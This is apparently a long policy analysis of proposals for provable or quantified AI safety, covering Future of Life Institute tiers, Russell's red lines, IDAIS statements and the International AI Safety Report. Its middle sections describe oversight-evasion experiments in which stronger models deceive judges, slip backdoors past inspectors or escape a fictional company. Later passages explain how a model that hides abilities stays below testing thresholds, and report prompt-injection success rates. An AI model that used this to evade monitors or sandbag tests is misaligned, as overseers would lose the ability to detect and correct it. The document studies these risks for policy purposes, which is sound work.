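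This is correct in principle, because one could prove any true property of a finite machine by checking every state. But 300 bits of memory have about 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Many systems have shorter proofs, but nothing guarantees that anyone can find one, so a system could be safe without anyone being able to prove it.

Their practical argument is stronger. Without a proof, people have to rely on evidence, and an AGI more capable than its testers could manipulate that evidence. This is a good reason not to trust such a system just because it passed its tests, but it makes proof necessary only for people who insist on certainty. A government willing to accept a tiny risk could also consider a calculated bound on that risk. Tegmark allowed for this in a talk in December 2023, when he said AGI should be illegal without provable safety bounds,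 or "without quantitative safety bounds at least".

### What the institute asked of governments in 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023) call for independent auditors to examine potentially dangerous systems before release. Governments would license large training runs and prohibit the release of any system that failed the audit. The recommendations do not require a proof of safety or a numerical bound on risk.

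The institute asked for much more in a policy it published two days before the same summit. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023) borrows the idea of four AI Safety Levels (ASL) from the AI company Anthropic, but makes the requirements legally binding:

| Level | Trigger | Evidence needed for release | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Negligible potential for harm | None | Nobody |
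| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, such as unreliable instructions for a bioweapon | Safety audits, including attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour | National authorities |
| ASL-3 | 10²⁶ operations in training, much greater risk of catastrophic misuse, or some ability to act alone | "Quantitative safety bounds": an assessment that keeps the risk of major harm "below authorized levels" | National authorities |
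| ASL-4 | 10²⁷ operations in training, or the potential to enable AGI | "Provable safety": formal verification that the model "provably meets required specifications" | A new international agency, or the UN Security Council until it exists |

The specifications required at ASL-4 cover cybersecurity, controllability, an off switch that nobody can remove, alignment with human values and robustness to malicious use. Some of these would be much harder to formalize than others. A computer scientist could write a formal rule about who may log in to a system, but specifying "alignment with human values" would require something close to a complete encoding of what people want.

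The policy also called for an immediate pause on all systems that did not meet its standards. It does not state how much risk a government should authorise at ASL-3, so two countries could adopt the same text and set risk limits that differ by a factor of a thousand.

Few other proposals were this strict. The institute compared 17 proposals, including its own, and found that seven placed the burden of proof on developers and four included numerical limits on risk, while Anthropic's policy did neither.

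### The tiers of 2025

In February 2025, the Future of Life Institute published *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools*, which classifies AI systems by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out multi-step tasks without much human oversight, strongly general if it can do a wide range of tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, and strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

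A month later the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, published *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay with nearly the same tiers but different evidence. He writes that the essay is compatible with the institute's official position but does not represent it.

| Tier | Trigger | Institute: evidence needed for release | Aguirre: evidence needed for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | None | None |
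| 1 | Strong in one | "Qualitative guarantees": safety audits | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | "Quantitative guarantees": an assessment that bounds the risk of major harm | A safety case that bounds the risk of major harm, plus independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three (AGI) | "Formal guarantees": formal verification that the system meets required specifications | A "safety case guaranteeing bounded risk of major harm", and compliance with required specifications |
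| 4 | More than 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ a second in use | Prohibited until countries agree to raise the limit | Prohibited until countries agree to raise the limit |

In the institute's version, national authorities carry out the Tier 1 audits, approve the Tier 2 assessment and certify the Tier 3 proof. They do this in every country where people can use the system, so a company that wanted to sell worldwide would have to satisfy the strictest government. Developers must also register a Tier 2 system with their own government before training it, and get approval for a safety and security plan before training a Tier 3 system. Aguirre keeps these training rules.

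The most important difference between the two versions is at Tier 3. The institute says a developer must prove mathematically that an AGI is controllable, including that it "will never resist being turned off". Aguirre defines a guarantee as a probability that something will happen, together with a reason to believe that probability. A sound calculation could meet this definition. He still hopes for proofs, perhaps first for programs that surround an AI system, but calls this "a very ambitious program".

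The institute dropped alignment with human values from its list of specifications in February 2025, which made its proof requirement somewhat more realistic. Aguirre's list includes alignment again, but there a safety case could address it with evidence other than proof.

Both versions leave the authorised level of risk blank. The institute cites nuclear power as a model for Tier 2 and says American plants must show an annual meltdown risk below one in a million. The regulator's actual benchmark is one in 10,000, and it is not binding.

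When the institute wrote the scheme, it placed OpenAI's o3 model in Tier 2. Newer models appear to belong in Tier 3. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes Anthropic's Mythos as finding thousands of unknown security flaws and writing working attacks without human guidance. A general-purpose model that can do this seems to be strong in all three properties. The requirement for proofs, which in early 2025 would mostly have affected future systems, would therefore now apply to existing ones.

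### What the institute asked of the Paris summit

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2025), which followed an interim version from November 2024, asks France, the host, to persuade companies to accept independent checks of their systems. It also asks national safety institutes to "objectively quantify" AI safety and risk levels before AI is in widespread use. This request would not bar a company from releasing a system with a bad result or no result.

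The institute also wanted the summit to set red lines against autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. It did not propose that developers prove their systems would not cross these lines.

At both summits, the institute asked governments for less than it called for in its own policy papers. This is understandable for meetings that work by consensus, but quoting only one document may misrepresent the institute's overall position.

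### Liability as an alternative to approval

Aguirre worries that a licensing system would take years to create, so he also proposes a change in liability law that could come sooner. The developer of a highly capable, general and autonomous system would be liable for any harm it caused, even without proof of negligence. Every company responsible for the system would share that liability, and executives could face personal penalties for gross negligence.

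Developers could return to ordinary liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive, or that it is safe. To show safety, a developer could offer either a proof or a risk analysis in which the expected harm is negligible, and an agency or approved auditor would judge the case. A company could thus release an AGI that had not been proven safe if it were willing to pay for the consequences.

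Liability works for harms a company can afford. If a system could do $10 trillion of damage and its developer is worth $500 billion, the developer would bear at most a twentieth of the cost. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong way to prevent large-scale risks and wants it mainly as a stopgap. He would also let judges halt dangerous activities.

### Russell's red lines

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, has separately argued for regulation that starts from forbidden behaviour. In testimony to the US Senate in July 2023, he proposed an off switch for systems that copy themselves or break into other computers. He also wanted regulators to recall systems that, for example, defame real people or help terrorists build biological weapons. He told the senators that the difficulty of preventing such behaviour does not excuse developers from doing so.

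In *Make AI Safe or Make Safe AI?*, a 2024 paper for UNESCO, Russell calls such limits red lines and says developers should have to show that their systems will not cross them. This makes the specification much easier to write, because a regulator only has to list some behaviour that almost everyone finds unacceptable, rather than define safety in general. A developer would still have to understand its system well enough to predict what it will do, but being unable to predict whether a product will hack into a hospital, for example, is a problem even without a legal requirement.

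Some red lines suit formal methods better than others. Engineers can define what it means for a program to copy itself to another computer, and may be able to prove that the surrounding software prevents it. A rule against helping terrorists depends on what the AI's answers mean, so developers would probably have to enforce it through testing and monitoring for a long time.

Russell's red lines also cover less than a general safety guarantee would, since a system could cause a financial crash without crossing any of them. He wants more in the long run, and told the Senate that provably safe forms of AI would eventually exist and that governments could then make them compulsory.

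### Grading the companies

The institute also pressures companies directly. The summer 2026 edition of its Safety Index grades nine of them on 37 indicators. Seven outside experts, including Russell, reviewed the evidence and gave grades in six areas. The institute then averaged their scores. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above D+ in "existential safety", which includes plans for keeping control of very advanced AI.

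The lack of numbers has been a recurring complaint. In the 2024 edition, Russell commented that nothing the companies were doing provided a quantitative guarantee of safety, and that systems built from giant black boxes might never provide one. With the winter 2025 edition, he said he was looking for proof that companies could reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, which is 10,000 times stricter than the American benchmark for reactor core damage. A stricter limit makes sense if everyone on Earth would bear the consequences, but by the 3/p rule, demonstrating it by testing alone would require 300 million years of operation without a failure.

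The 2026 edition makes milder demands. The Future of Life Institute finds that company safety frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds". It advises Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk, and tells OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable, but this advice does not call for a formal proof.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or withdrawn promises to pause unilaterally if they approach a danger threshold. In the Index, Russell comments that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The news site Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), interprets the findings as a sign that voluntary safety measures are eroding before governments have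 a lasting replacement.

The grades are informed opinions rather than measurements of risk. Each reviewer chooses how to weigh the indicators, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Some indicators also reflect the institute's own campaigns. For example, one is whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute organised. These limitations matter less for the complaint about missing numbers, which anyone can check against the companies' published frameworks.

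### The Compton constant

Tegmark has also worked towards the kind of number he wants companies to provide. With three colleagues at MIT, he proposed estimating the "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of a superintelligent AI. It is named after the physicist Arthur Compton, who, in a story the researchers call apocryphal, supported the first nuclear test after estimating a less than 3 in 100,000 chance that it would ignite the atmosphere.

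In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied whether a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one. They had language models play four games in which one side tried to defeat oversight and the other to maintain it. They calculated Elo ratings from the results, as in chess, and compared each model's skill in a game with its general ability.

They then modelled a chain of supervision, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which, if it passes, checks a stronger one still. Every link has to hold. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated these success rates with the best number of links:

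| Game | What the stronger system tries to do | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Persuade a weaker judge of a false answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Hide its identity from five other players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Slip a hidden flaw past a code inspector | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

The debate figure is not very encouraging, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The other three figures suggest that oversight would usually fail at this gap, and more often at larger ones.

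None of these figures is an estimate of the Compton constant. In Wargames, another language model decided whether the AI had escaped from an imaginary company. In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often mainly because more of their flawed programs worked, not because they hid the flaws better. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that they only instructed the models to behave deceptively, and that links in a real chain might not fail independently. They call the work a small first step and hope that more realistic experiments will eventually yield an estimate.

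They also point out that the constant would cover a single attempt at control. If people had to succeed once a year, with a 10% chance of failure each time, their chance of still being in control would fall below half in the seventh year. A regulator would therefore need to know how large the risk is and how often it arises.

Tegmark has put the constant above 90% for a race to AGI, a personal judgement that the experiments do not establish. Expert opinion varies widely. Engels and colleagues cite a range of 10% to 20% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and note that the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers the risk negligible. Companies that had to calculate the constant would at least have to show their assumptions. But today's methods could not show that it was below 3 in 100,000, let alone Russell's one in a hundred million.

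### A demand that nobody can meet

Critics doubt that anyone will ever satisfy the strongest demands for provable safety. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thinks a proof about a real AGI might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. He also suspects that the only AGI anyone could prove safe would be a fictitious one requiring an infeasible amount of computing power. If he is right, requiring a safety proof for AGI would in effect ban it permanently.

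Advocates accept that developers cannot meet the demand for provable safety today, and see this as a reason to wait. In its answers to objections, the Future of Life Institute says that companies have produced "zero evidence" of having solved the control problem. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that anyone who prefers a different approach should explain how it guarantees success.

This is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on developers. If a company says its product might escape human control and cannot show that it won't, the public has no obligation to accept the risk. But the argument doesn't show that only a formal proof should count, since regulators approve airliners without proof that they will never crash. A government could put the burden on developers and accept a strong safety case, which is close to Aguirre's position.

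The case for waiting also depends on how much harm the delay would do. Aguirre argues that if AGI proves greatly beneficial, almost everyone will still enjoy those benefits after a delay. He acknowledges that slower progress against disease would be "a real cost", but expects specialised AI tools to provide most of the benefits anyway. About 60 million people die each year, so "almost everyone" is fair for a delay of two or three years but less so for one of thirty. Advocates cannot say how long the delay would last, because nobody knows when, or whether, a guarantee will become possible.

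Another objection is that a country with strict standards would fall behind its rivals. The institute replies that an uncontrollable AGI is most dangerous to the country that builds it, so any lead would be short-lived. This reply is convincing if losing control is likely, but a government that puts the risk at 1% and expects a rival to gain a decisive military advantage might still choose to race. The institute expects countries that recognise the danger to adopt standards at home and then work together to stop others from building such systems. But governments would first have to agree on how great the danger is, and the institute's attempt to measure it has so far produced only results from games.

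## Statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety

Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell have also joined Chinese scientists in asking governments for safety requirements, at meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The meetings have produced five statements since 2023. The 2024 Venice statement has the most developed standard of evidence. Developers of systems above certain levels of capability would have to submit a "high-confidence safety case", a quantitative analysis that would convince scientists. This standard is stricter than what most governments or companies have proposed, but it does not require a formal proof.

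### Who meets and who signs

Four scientists convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023: Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum now runs the meetings. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, an overview by the research group FAR.AI, the forum takes no money from corporate AI labs.

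The signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* grew from 19 names at Oxford to 32 at Shanghai in 2025. Some signatories work for companies that the proposals would regulate. Zhang Peng, who runs the Chinese AI developer Zhipu, signed in Beijing, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. Other signatories include an official of Singapore's media and technology regulator and two staff members of CAICT, a Chinese state think tank.

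None of these signatures commits an employer or a government to anything. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, marks the Beijing and Venice statements as "enacted", but this only means that the Dialogues issued them. The "consensus" is also only among invited participants. Yann LeCun, who considers the risk of losing control negligible, is not on any of the first four lists of signatories.

### Red lines at Oxford and Beijing

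The Oxford signatories wanted governments to define red lines and to shut down any system that crossed one, including all its copies. They wrote that developers "should" convince regulators, before releasing a system, that it will not cross the lines. Developers of the most advanced models should also do this while training them. The statement does not define the lines or name any acceptable evidence.

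CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from Russell's research centre at Berkeley, prints the statement in both languages. The Chinese version is stricter because it says developers "must" show this to regulators to obtain their approval, which amounts to a licence. The English version does not specify what happens if a regulator is not satisfied. Russell's own comment in the announcement was closer to the Chinese version. He said that developers who cannot demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop."

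Five months later, the participants defined the red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), agreed in Beijing:

- **Replication or improvement:** no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help.
- **Power seeking:** none should act to increase its power and influence "unduly".
- **Weapons:** none should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
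- **Cyberattacks:** none should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception:** none should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception cover what a system can do as well as what it does. To meet them, a developer would have to show that the model is incapable of the act or that something outside the model would stop it. Showing that the model behaves well would not be enough. Evidence of compliance with the other four red lines also depends on the one on deception, because test results mean little if a model can consistently mislead its testers.

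The Beijing statement appeared two months before Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and their co-authors published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It makes developers responsible for demonstrating "convincingly" that their systems will not cross its red lines, "such as through rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". Proof is only one of three examples, so a developer could comply with tests alone. The signatories did not set a capability level at which this duty begins, although they wanted governments to register models above certain levels of computing power or capability.

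### The Venice framework

At Venice in September 2024, participants worked out how governments could enforce the red lines. They concluded that testing gives only a coarse understanding of a model and is "insufficient to provide safety guarantees for advanced AI systems". IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) sets out a procedure that would work roughly like this:

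1. Governments require developers to test their models regularly for worrying capabilities.
2. A model below an "early-warning threshold", a capability level suggesting that it may come close to a red line, needs only limited testing.
3. For a model above the threshold, the developer submits a high-confidence safety case to its own national authority. For sufficiently advanced systems, the case also covers the company's incentives and accountability.
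4. Independent auditors check the developer's claims, with access to its staff, systems and records.
5. After release, automated checks confirm that the assumptions of the safety case still hold, and safely shut the model down if someone uses it outside the conditions the case covers.

For the red line on replication, for example, a government might set the threshold at completing half the steps needed to copy a model to an outside server. A model that completed 10% of the steps would need only routine tests, while one that completed 60% would need a safety case explaining, for instance, why the data centre's controls would stop it from finishing.

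The second step is the weak point because the threshold depends on testing. A model that hides an ability stays below the threshold, so its developer never has to write the safety case that might have exposed the problem. Setting the threshold well short of the red line helps if testers slightly underestimate a model, but not if the model deliberately fails the tests.

The obligations also weaken at each step. Developers "must" demonstrate that their systems will not cross the lines and "should" submit a safety case, but governments only "could" require independent experts to approve it before further training or deployment. A country could therefore follow most of the framework and still let a company release a model whose safety case no independent expert had approved.

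The signatories wanted countries to recognise one another's frameworks. A developer might then not have to satisfy each government separately, which the Future of Life Institute's tiers would require. An international body would first agree on minimum measures, such as registering models, and could later set standards for checking compliance. Countries could deny market access to those that did not comply. For this to work, governments would need comparable thresholds, but the statement gives no figures for any of them. It proposes international funds for research on verifying a developer's test results and safeguards while protecting confidential information.

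### Two versions of one sentence

Two published versions of the Venice statement define a high-confidence safety case differently. One calls it "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community" that the system's design is safe. The other appears in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the meeting. That version asks developers to show "a low probability of harm in a transparent, explainable manner".

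The first version is official. AGORA's copy has the same wording and links to the official source. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2024), a news item from Zhang's institute that republishes the Safe AI Forum's account, also has the same English text. The official Chinese translation printed with it also asks developers to quantify the case in a way that would convince scientists.

The magazine may have printed an earlier draft. In its version, the research funds should also grow to a third of AI research and development spending, the share that the Oxford and Beijing statements recommended for developers' safety spending. The official Venice text specifies only "a significant fraction".

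The official wording requires numbers and specifies whom they must convince, but not what they should measure. The magazine's wording specifies a quantity, the probability of harm, and requires an argument that people can follow, but it names no audience, and "low" could mean one in a hundred or one in a billion. A regulator would need parts of both: a stated harm, a limit on its probability, and a derivation that outsiders can inspect.

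The standard "convince the scientific community" is also hard to apply because experts' estimates of the risk from AI range from negligible to more than 90%. Scientists who think the risk is negligible might accept a weak case, while others might reject any case for a system built on a large neural network. A regulator would have to choose the reviewers, and that choice could determine whether the case is accepted.

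Both versions describe this kind of safety case as common practice in other safety-critical engineering. That is fair for reactor risk assessments but less so for aircraft software, where the US Federal Aviation Administration relies mostly on evidence of a disciplined development process. The UK AI Security Institute defines a safety case as a structured argument supported by evidence, and its definition doesn't require numbers either.

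### How a high-confidence case differs from a proof

A formal proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. A safety case must also give reasons to believe the assumptions, so it can contain a proof but needs other evidence too.

A developer might prove that the software around a model never opens an outside connection without an operator's signed approval. The safety case for the replication red line must also show that technicians installed this software correctly, that the model has no other route out, and that it can't trick an operator into signing. A proof about the software wouldn't support those claims, but tests, inspections and records of past mistakes could.

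"High confidence" and "low probability of harm" are also different quantities. As with the grid's world model, the chance that the argument is wrong can be larger than the risk calculated in it. If reviewers are 95% confident in a case with an estimated yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, a cautious regulator would treat the total risk as about 5%. The Venice statement doesn't specify the confidence or the probability, so a government that adopted it would have to choose both.

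### Shanghai and London

The next meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, was about AI systems that deceive people. The signatories of its statement, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, declared that some systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that earlier statements had mostly placed such risks in the future. Concordia AI, which follows AI safety policy in China, is not a neutral observer, because its chief executive signed the statement.

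According to FAR.AI's overview, the signatories called for developers of advanced models to provide safety assurance, including rigorous evaluations, attempts to provoke failures, and monitoring before and after release. They also wanted red lines that countries could verify, an international body to coordinate the standards, and research on systems that are "safe by design". Their evidence of deception strengthens the Venice argument against relying on tests and makes hidden abilities a more serious problem for the Venice thresholds.

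The fifth statement, agreed at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, is about people who misuse AI. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Bengio, Yao, Zhang and Russell among the signatories. The signatories warned that within a year, groups or individuals with very few resources would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that previously only states could.

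Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) has the full text, which proposes that governments and developers jointly set thresholds of hacking ability that trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. A "legal compact" would make these rules binding. For biology, the authorities would get early access to potentially dangerous systems, so that developers do not make the important judgements alone. The text does not mention safety cases or red lines.

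Testing is better suited to this task than to the one set at Venice. If a model breaks into a well-defended system during a test, that is good evidence that it is dangerous, but a failed attempt is weak evidence that it is safe. The London rule could therefore catch models that display a dangerous ability, but it would miss those that conceal one. It also doesn't state what a developer must show to end a delay.

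The London signatories mention formal verification only as one way to make important digital infrastructure harder to attack. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme had moved in the same direction a few months earlier. The signatories say some frontier systems can now find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. If so, these systems have nearly or already crossed the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, but the statement does not address what should happen to them.

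### Influence on governments

The organisers have made broad claims about the Dialogues' influence. FAR.AI reports that the scientists presented the Beijing red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm". In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang says that many governments, including China's, have used the statements as a "critical and credible source of references" for policies and regulations. He does not name a policy or regulation, though he may know of cases that are not public.

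The clearest similarity is in a risk management framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets out red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers such as self-replication, deception and cyberattacks, and the laboratory's researchers then checked 18 models against them. The laboratory is a state-backed institute that co-hosted the 2025 meeting, and its researchers had signed the Venice statement. The Dialogues probably contributed to the framework, but Concordia AI also compares it to those of AI developers elsewhere, and it could equally have been based on those. The framework is guidance for developers and has no legal force.

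Evidence of influence on the Chinese government is weaker. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, supports risk assessments and shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise. This resembles part of the Venice framework. However, the conference rather than the central government issued the plan, and Concordia AI found no clear arrangements for carrying it out. The plan's safety measures do not include a safety case.

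China's foreign ministry had already said that AI should always remain under human control in its Global AI Governance Initiative, released in October 2023, about two weeks before the Dialogues' first publication, the Oxford statement. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by the American research institute MIRI, includes the initiative. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) contains the same demand, so its wording may come from China's own earlier policy.

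Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a more gradual influence in its study of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a government-backed coalition of Chinese institutions. It credits the association's creation to Chinese experts who had long warned of catastrophic risks, and sees the association as evidence that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems without a treaty. Several such experts met regularly at the Dialogues, but the effect of these meetings is hard to separate from that of other contacts.

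By July 2025, 22 Chinese companies had signed voluntary safety commitments promoted by CAICT. The commitments include testing but do not define the frontier risks that companies should prevent. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek did not join the second round, and that none of the Chinese companies that signed separate international commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them.

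## The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus

Several scientists who sign the Dialogues' statements also help produce the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, which describe the state of research instead of making demands on governments. Both documents treat safety guarantees as a research topic, though the Consensus gave that topic much less space in 2026 than in 2025.

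### How scientists write the Report

Bengio and colleagues wrote the February 2026 edition with a team of more than 30 writers. Outside specialists read early drafts. A combined draft then went to a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior scientific advisers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers decided which comments to accept.

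The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report. The governments that nominate the panel's members do not approve the text, and the panel gives "technical feedback only". Neither the panel nor the Report endorses any regulatory approach.

The International AI Safety Report can state that a proof method does not work on large models, but not whether a government should stop a developer who has no proof. It describes policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may commit to measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed. A law requiring a guarantee before release would be one response, because developers would then bear most of the burden of waiting. Governments could also allow releases and require companies to report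 incidents, so that evidence arrives sooner. The Report does not choose between such options.

The team also publishes shorter updates because the field can change within months. *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (2025), published in October, covers new capabilities and their effect on biological risks, cybersecurity and human oversight. *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (2025), published in November, reviews research on technical safeguards and risk management.

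### Guarantees in successive editions

The first edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), contains the bluntest statement about proof. It identifies many technical approaches that reduce risk, but concludes that "existing methods are insufficient to prove that systems are safe". It leaves out legal and political measures, although it describes them as equally important.

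The first full edition, in January 2025, reported that experts disagreed about whether people might lose control of AI within several years. In the passage the 2025 Consensus quotes, some considered this implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm could be so severe. The Consensus also credits the Report with a list of methods for analysing risks that have not yet occurred, including probabilistic risk assessment, which reactor analysts use. It notes that AI developers do not yet use such methods widely. A regulator in early 2025 would therefore have struggled to obtain even a calculated estimate of the risk, let alone a proof of safety.

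In 2026 Bengio and colleagues summed up technical safeguards by a more practical standard, writing that they "do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts". They discuss mathematical proofs in one short paragraph and give three limitations:

- The proofs assume that the conditions of testing match those of real use.
- Nobody has tried them against many types of attacker.
- Researchers cannot yet apply them to large models.

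The third limitation is the most serious for a law about frontier AI. The first is loosely worded, because a proof rests on assumptions, not tests. But those assumptions can also fail in use, as with the tank's valve.

The 2026 edition also lists safety cases among methods of risk analysis. It notes that researchers have explored them for frontier AI and that some developers' safety frameworks mention them. These frameworks commonly call for either a safety case or an analysis of the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Unlike the rules for aircraft and reactors, they typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk.

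The 2026 edition describes "defence-in-depth", in which developers and governments combine several imperfect safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. A developer might train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor its use. The edition describes progress with such combinations since January 2025.

However, layers of safeguards do not guarantee safety, especially against people who can keep trying. The Report charts how often prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, succeeds against developers' models within ten attempts. The rate has fallen but remains fairly high. For example, if each attempt independently has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

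### The evidence for "little use"

At the end of the 2026 edition's section on technical safeguards, in a passage about gaps in the evidence, Bengio and colleagues write that developers almost always use adversarial training, in which they attack a model and teach it to resist. But formal verification and interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, "have seen little use to date in production systems".

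The statement is probably right, but the two sources it cites give it little support. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a research programme and does not survey what companies do. The Report cites the other source elsewhere for research on interpretability.

A summary table has a similar problem. It groups interpretability with "safety verification tools" and describes current methods as "rarely competitive" in practice. It cites AxBench, a benchmark on which simple techniques for steering language models beat a popular interpretability method. AxBench is good evidence about that method, but it did not test mathematical proofs.

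Developers may avoid formal verification because it cannot handle their models, which the Report's point about scale supports, or because no law requires them to use it. Companies also neglect methods that work. The 2026 Consensus says that developers could probably have prevented some recent incidents with established techniques such as monitoring and adversarial testing. Low use is therefore weak evidence against a method, and the technical limitations matter more. The Report records "significant debate among experts" about how promising both approaches are.

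Claude's proofs about widely used software libraries do not contradict the Report, because they concern ordinary code.

### How contributors agree on the Consensus

The Singapore Consensus grew out of a one-day conference on 26 April 2025. A planning committee of eight, including Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, prepared a draft from the Report and other research agendas. More than 100 participants from 11 countries then commented in writing and in person, and the writers revised the text over several rounds. The contributors included David Dalrymple of ARIA and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several government institutes, all in a personal capacity.

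Participants from 13 countries met for the second edition on 18 and 19 May 2026. The steering committee had grown to 14 members. One new member was Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies.

The Consensus covers technical research on general-purpose AI and excludes policy research. It identifies priorities but gives no agreed ranking, and the 2026 Consensus acknowledges that contributors disagree about which should come first. It does touch on policy, asking governments to make frontier developers report more about their systems and warning that better techniques will achieve little if companies have no incentive to use them. It also calls for agreed risk thresholds, but it gives no figures and does not ask developers to prove safety before release.

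### Three lines of research

The 2025 edition had a section called "Guaranteed safety by design", which named three lines of research on building systems that meet their specification with certainty or with a guaranteed probability.

Tegmark's group used verifiable program synthesis to turn a neural network's method of addition into code and prove the code correct. The 2025 Consensus adds that this limits what the resulting program can do, because much knowledge is hard to translate into code. A physicist could write down an algorithm for steering a rocket, but not the one their brain uses to recognise their mother. This limit makes the program safer, but the method may not work for many of the tasks for which people need neural networks.

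Researchers on world models with formal guarantees try to describe an AI system's effects on its surroundings in a form that others can verify. Some of these models use probabilities. A model of braking, for example, could give the chance that a car needs more than 40 metres to stop. Other models simplify the laws of physics in a way that never understates the danger. For the same car, such a model would give a maximum stopping distance that holds if the road is no more slippery than the model allows. The contributors admit that both kinds of model are hard to build.

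Compositional verification means building a system from small parts, each with its own proof, starting with the hardware. If three parts each have at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a year, and the system is safe as long as all three work, its chance of failure is at most three in a million, whether or not the failures are independent. But each part must guarantee what the other parts' proofs assume about it. If the tank's control program is proven safe on the assumption that a new gauge reading arrives every minute, but the operating system guarantees only that a reading will arrive eventually, the tank can still overflow even though both proofs are valid.

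The 2025 contributors suggested that developers could apply such guarantees to only some parts of a system, leaving less for people to control actively. They also mentioned a theoretical obstacle, Ashby's Law of Requisite Variety, which they took to mean that safety guarantees generally require a control system at least as complex as what it controls. This is not a strict rule about size. The tank's small blocking program can restrain a large neural network because the network can only open and shut a valve. A gatekeeper for an AI agent with internet access would have to judge far more kinds of action, and there the law is a real difficulty. The 2026 edition doesn't mention the law.

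### From two sections to one

The 2025 edition had another section, on verification, which called quantitative methods "a strong potential foundation" for safe systems. The 2026 edition merges both sections into one short passage and reduces the three lines of research to a sentence. The wording also became more cautious:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Guaranteed safety by design"; "Quantitative and formal verification" | "Quantitative verification of safety properties" |
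| What a number would limit | Risk | "The likelihood of certain behaviors" |
| What a proof about code or containment would show | That it meets "precise specifications" | That it has "specific safety-related properties" |
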